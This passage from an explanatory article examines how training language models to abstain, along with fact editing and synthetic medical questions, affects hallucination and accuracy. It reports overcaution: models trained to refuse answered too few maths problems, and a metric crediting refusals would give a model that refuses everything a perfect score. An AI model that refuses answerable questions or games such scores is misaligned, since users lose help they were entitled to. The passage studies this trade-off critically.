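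Unsupported claims fell by more than three quarters, but supported claims also fell by half. Most of the new model's refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, so those refusals were appropriate. On a broader test of 500 people, places and other subjects, the new model sometimes refused to answer questions about well-known ones.

A single score can hide this trade-off. One of the paper's measures counts each refusal as a fully supported answer, which raises the new model's result on the biographies from 56.2% to 76.4%. By that measure, a model that refused all 500 requests would score 100%. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement reflects a more cautious policy rather than better answers to the same questions.

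### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, instead of teaching it the fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with that phrase. With training stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all the new questions, it was right on 36%, wrong on 22% and abstained on 41%, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong after ordinary training. The change resulted in about 35 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right answers per 100 questions.

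It is less certain that this caution transfers properly to other subjects. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and substituted "I don't know" if none was right. The training questions came from CRAG, a collection of factual questions with documents. On school mathematics problems, the trained model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Its error rate of 6.4% was the lowest of any model in that test, but it answered too few problems to be useful.

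Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, to 16.3%. This may be because the model had learned to give short answers without working them out.

Preference training gives a model comparisons between answers and makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer confident replies, this can encourage guessing, but the comparisons can also favour refusing questions that the model cannot answer. Wei and colleagues tried both the usual method (RLHF) and a version that favours such refusals (RLKF). These are the results on new CRAG questions when the model could read retrieved documents, with abstentions found by subtraction:

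| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| right answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| preference training (RLHF) | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| preference training that favours refusals (RLKF) | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |

Their own method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned more. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Abstaining earns *r*, which the researchers varied. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, so answering pays only if

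*q* > (1 + *r*) ÷ 2.

This applies the argument for penalised scoring to training. The same model and CRAG questions gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Behaviour changed in the direction the formula predicts. Moving from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by fewer than four per 100 questions. The next step reduced right answers by six and wrong answers by fewer than four.

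Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward, but this depends on their score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If each wrong answer lost three points instead, the model in the last row would come first, at 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 = 3.1, compared with −1.6 for the model trained with a reward of zero. A hospital might reasonably choose that more cautious model.

The software samples several replies to each question and compares each reward with the group's average, so it does not need a list of what the model knows. Suppose a right reply earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If three of four replies are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is −0.75, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If two replies are right, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. If abstaining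 earned −1, all four rewards in the first group would be identical and the model would learn nothing from it.

This training carried over to other questions much better than the fixed "I don't know" labels did. On three other sets of factual questions, again with documents, wrong answers fell from 49–73% to 15–25%, and right answers increased on all three. On the mathematics problems, the model got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

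Without documents, the gain came almost entirely from the models declining to answer. Averaged over the four sets of factual questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave right answers 18.6% of the time, down from 22.7%. The training taught the models when to answer but could not supply facts they had never learned. Both models are small and from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

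### Editing one fact

Fine-tuning adjusts a model through many small steps. Direct editing instead changes a few of the model's internal numbers to alter one particular statement it produces. The software locates the part of the model that most affects the answer, then adjusts it to make the new answer probable. The adjustment is meant to leave other answers the same.

Suppose developers edit the tenant's chatbot so that "The time limit for a small-claims appeal is" continues with "30 days" instead of "60 days". They then have to check much more than that sentence:

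| Question | Answer before the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to appeal? | 60 days | 30 days |
| The court ruled on 3 March. Can I appeal on 20 April? | yes | no |
| When does a judgment of 3 March become final if nobody appeals? | after 2 May | after 2 April |
| How long is the limit in the next state? | 60 days | 60 days |

The edit targets the first row. The model may still get the second wrong, because it may not work out the answer from the time limit. It may have learned from other text that tenants have "about two months", and the edit doesn't change that association. A model that first writes down the limit and then counts the days is more likely to get the second row right, because the corrected number is then in the text it uses to produce the answer.

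The last row tests for the opposite mistake, in which a correction spreads too far. The Bergadena experiment shows that a new fact can disturb old facts with similar names. It used fine-tuning, however, so it does not measure how often direct edits cause this problem. In a system with retrieval, changing the rule on one page avoids this risk to the model's stored knowledge. The model can then use the new page for all three questions about the tenant's own state.

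### Ten thousand synthetic medical questions

If collected failures are too few, a model can write more questions like them. In *SAGE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 of the medical questions that two older Qwen models had failed to solve. Their software matched these to terms in MeSH, the medical vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then wrote new questions about single terms, using their official definitions, and about combinations of terms. New terms in those questions became starting points for the next round.

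The researchers used the resulting 10,000 questions to train a fresh Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with copies trained on other sets. The scores are averages over five medical multiple-choice tests:

| Training set | Examples | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| the original 1,000 questions, with worked solutions | 1,000 | 63.4% |
| questions from a rival method with the same starting set | 10,000 | 63.7% |
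| SAGE questions | 10,000 | 68.1% |
| a larger set of existing medical questions | 23,000 | 67.4% |
| rewritten MeSH definitions | 98,000 | 50.2% |
| questions made from MeSH definitions | 230,000 | 46.3% |

These sets differ in content as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size alone. Still, the largest set produced the lowest score, which suggests that the number of examples is a poor predictor of the result.

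Compared with training on the original 1,000 questions, training on the SAGE set raised accuracy on three of the five tests and lowered it on two. The biggest gain was on graduate-level science questions, from 43.9% to 61.5%. Three of the tests, not including the graduate-level one, come from the same sources as the starting questions, so they are a weaker check on unseen topics.

The results on hallucination are much less impressive. On questions about fabricated medical matters, which a good answer would recognise as flawed, the SAGE model hallucinated 89.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% and 91.6% for two rival methods. A model that accepts about nine in ten false questions is not safe to give advice, although Li and colleagues stress that its rate is the lowest. On a medical test of common misconceptions, SAGE's rate was 20.6%, compared with 22.6% and 32.7%.

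The rate was probably high because every training question had an answer. The model was trained to choose among options, and nothing in that training taught it that a question might be nonsense. The same tendency to always pick an answer could contribute to the weak results of specialised medical models in Kim's comparison.

Synthetic questions can also teach new errors. The software kept a question only if its answer matched the majority of three further answers from the same small model, which does not catch mistakes the model makes consistently. Clinicians did not check the whole set. One of the paper's examples correctly diagnoses a lump on the wrist as a ganglion cyst, but explains that such cysts arise from "the ganglia of the tendon sheaths". Ganglia are clusters of nerve cells and have nothing to do with ganglion cysts, but a multiple-choice test would miss this error because the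 diagnosis is correct. The similar name seems to have led the software to ganglion cysts from "spinal ganglia" in an earlier question about chronic pain.

### Deciding what to do with a failure

The welfare office could sort its failures by asking its model each failed question 20 times, without giving it any documents. If a few of the answers are right, the model has probably learned the fact, and training on the right answer may also help with other facts it gets right only some of the time. If none is right, training will probably correct only that closing date, and the office would do better to add every town's date to the documents the chatbot searches.

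Even then, the failed question can help the model practise a skill. Wei and colleagues trained their models to use documents better and to choose better when to abstain, and the models improved on sets of questions not used in training. The office could train its chatbot in the same way, with some questions whose answers are in its documents and some whose answers are missing. It should include plenty of questions that the chatbot already gets right, or the chatbot may learn to refuse everything.

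The office should test the retrained chatbot with questions about other grants and towns, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If wrong answers fall from 10% to 4% while abstentions rise from 5% to 30%, right answers fall from 85% to 66%, so the chatbot misleads fewer claimants but also helps fewer of them.
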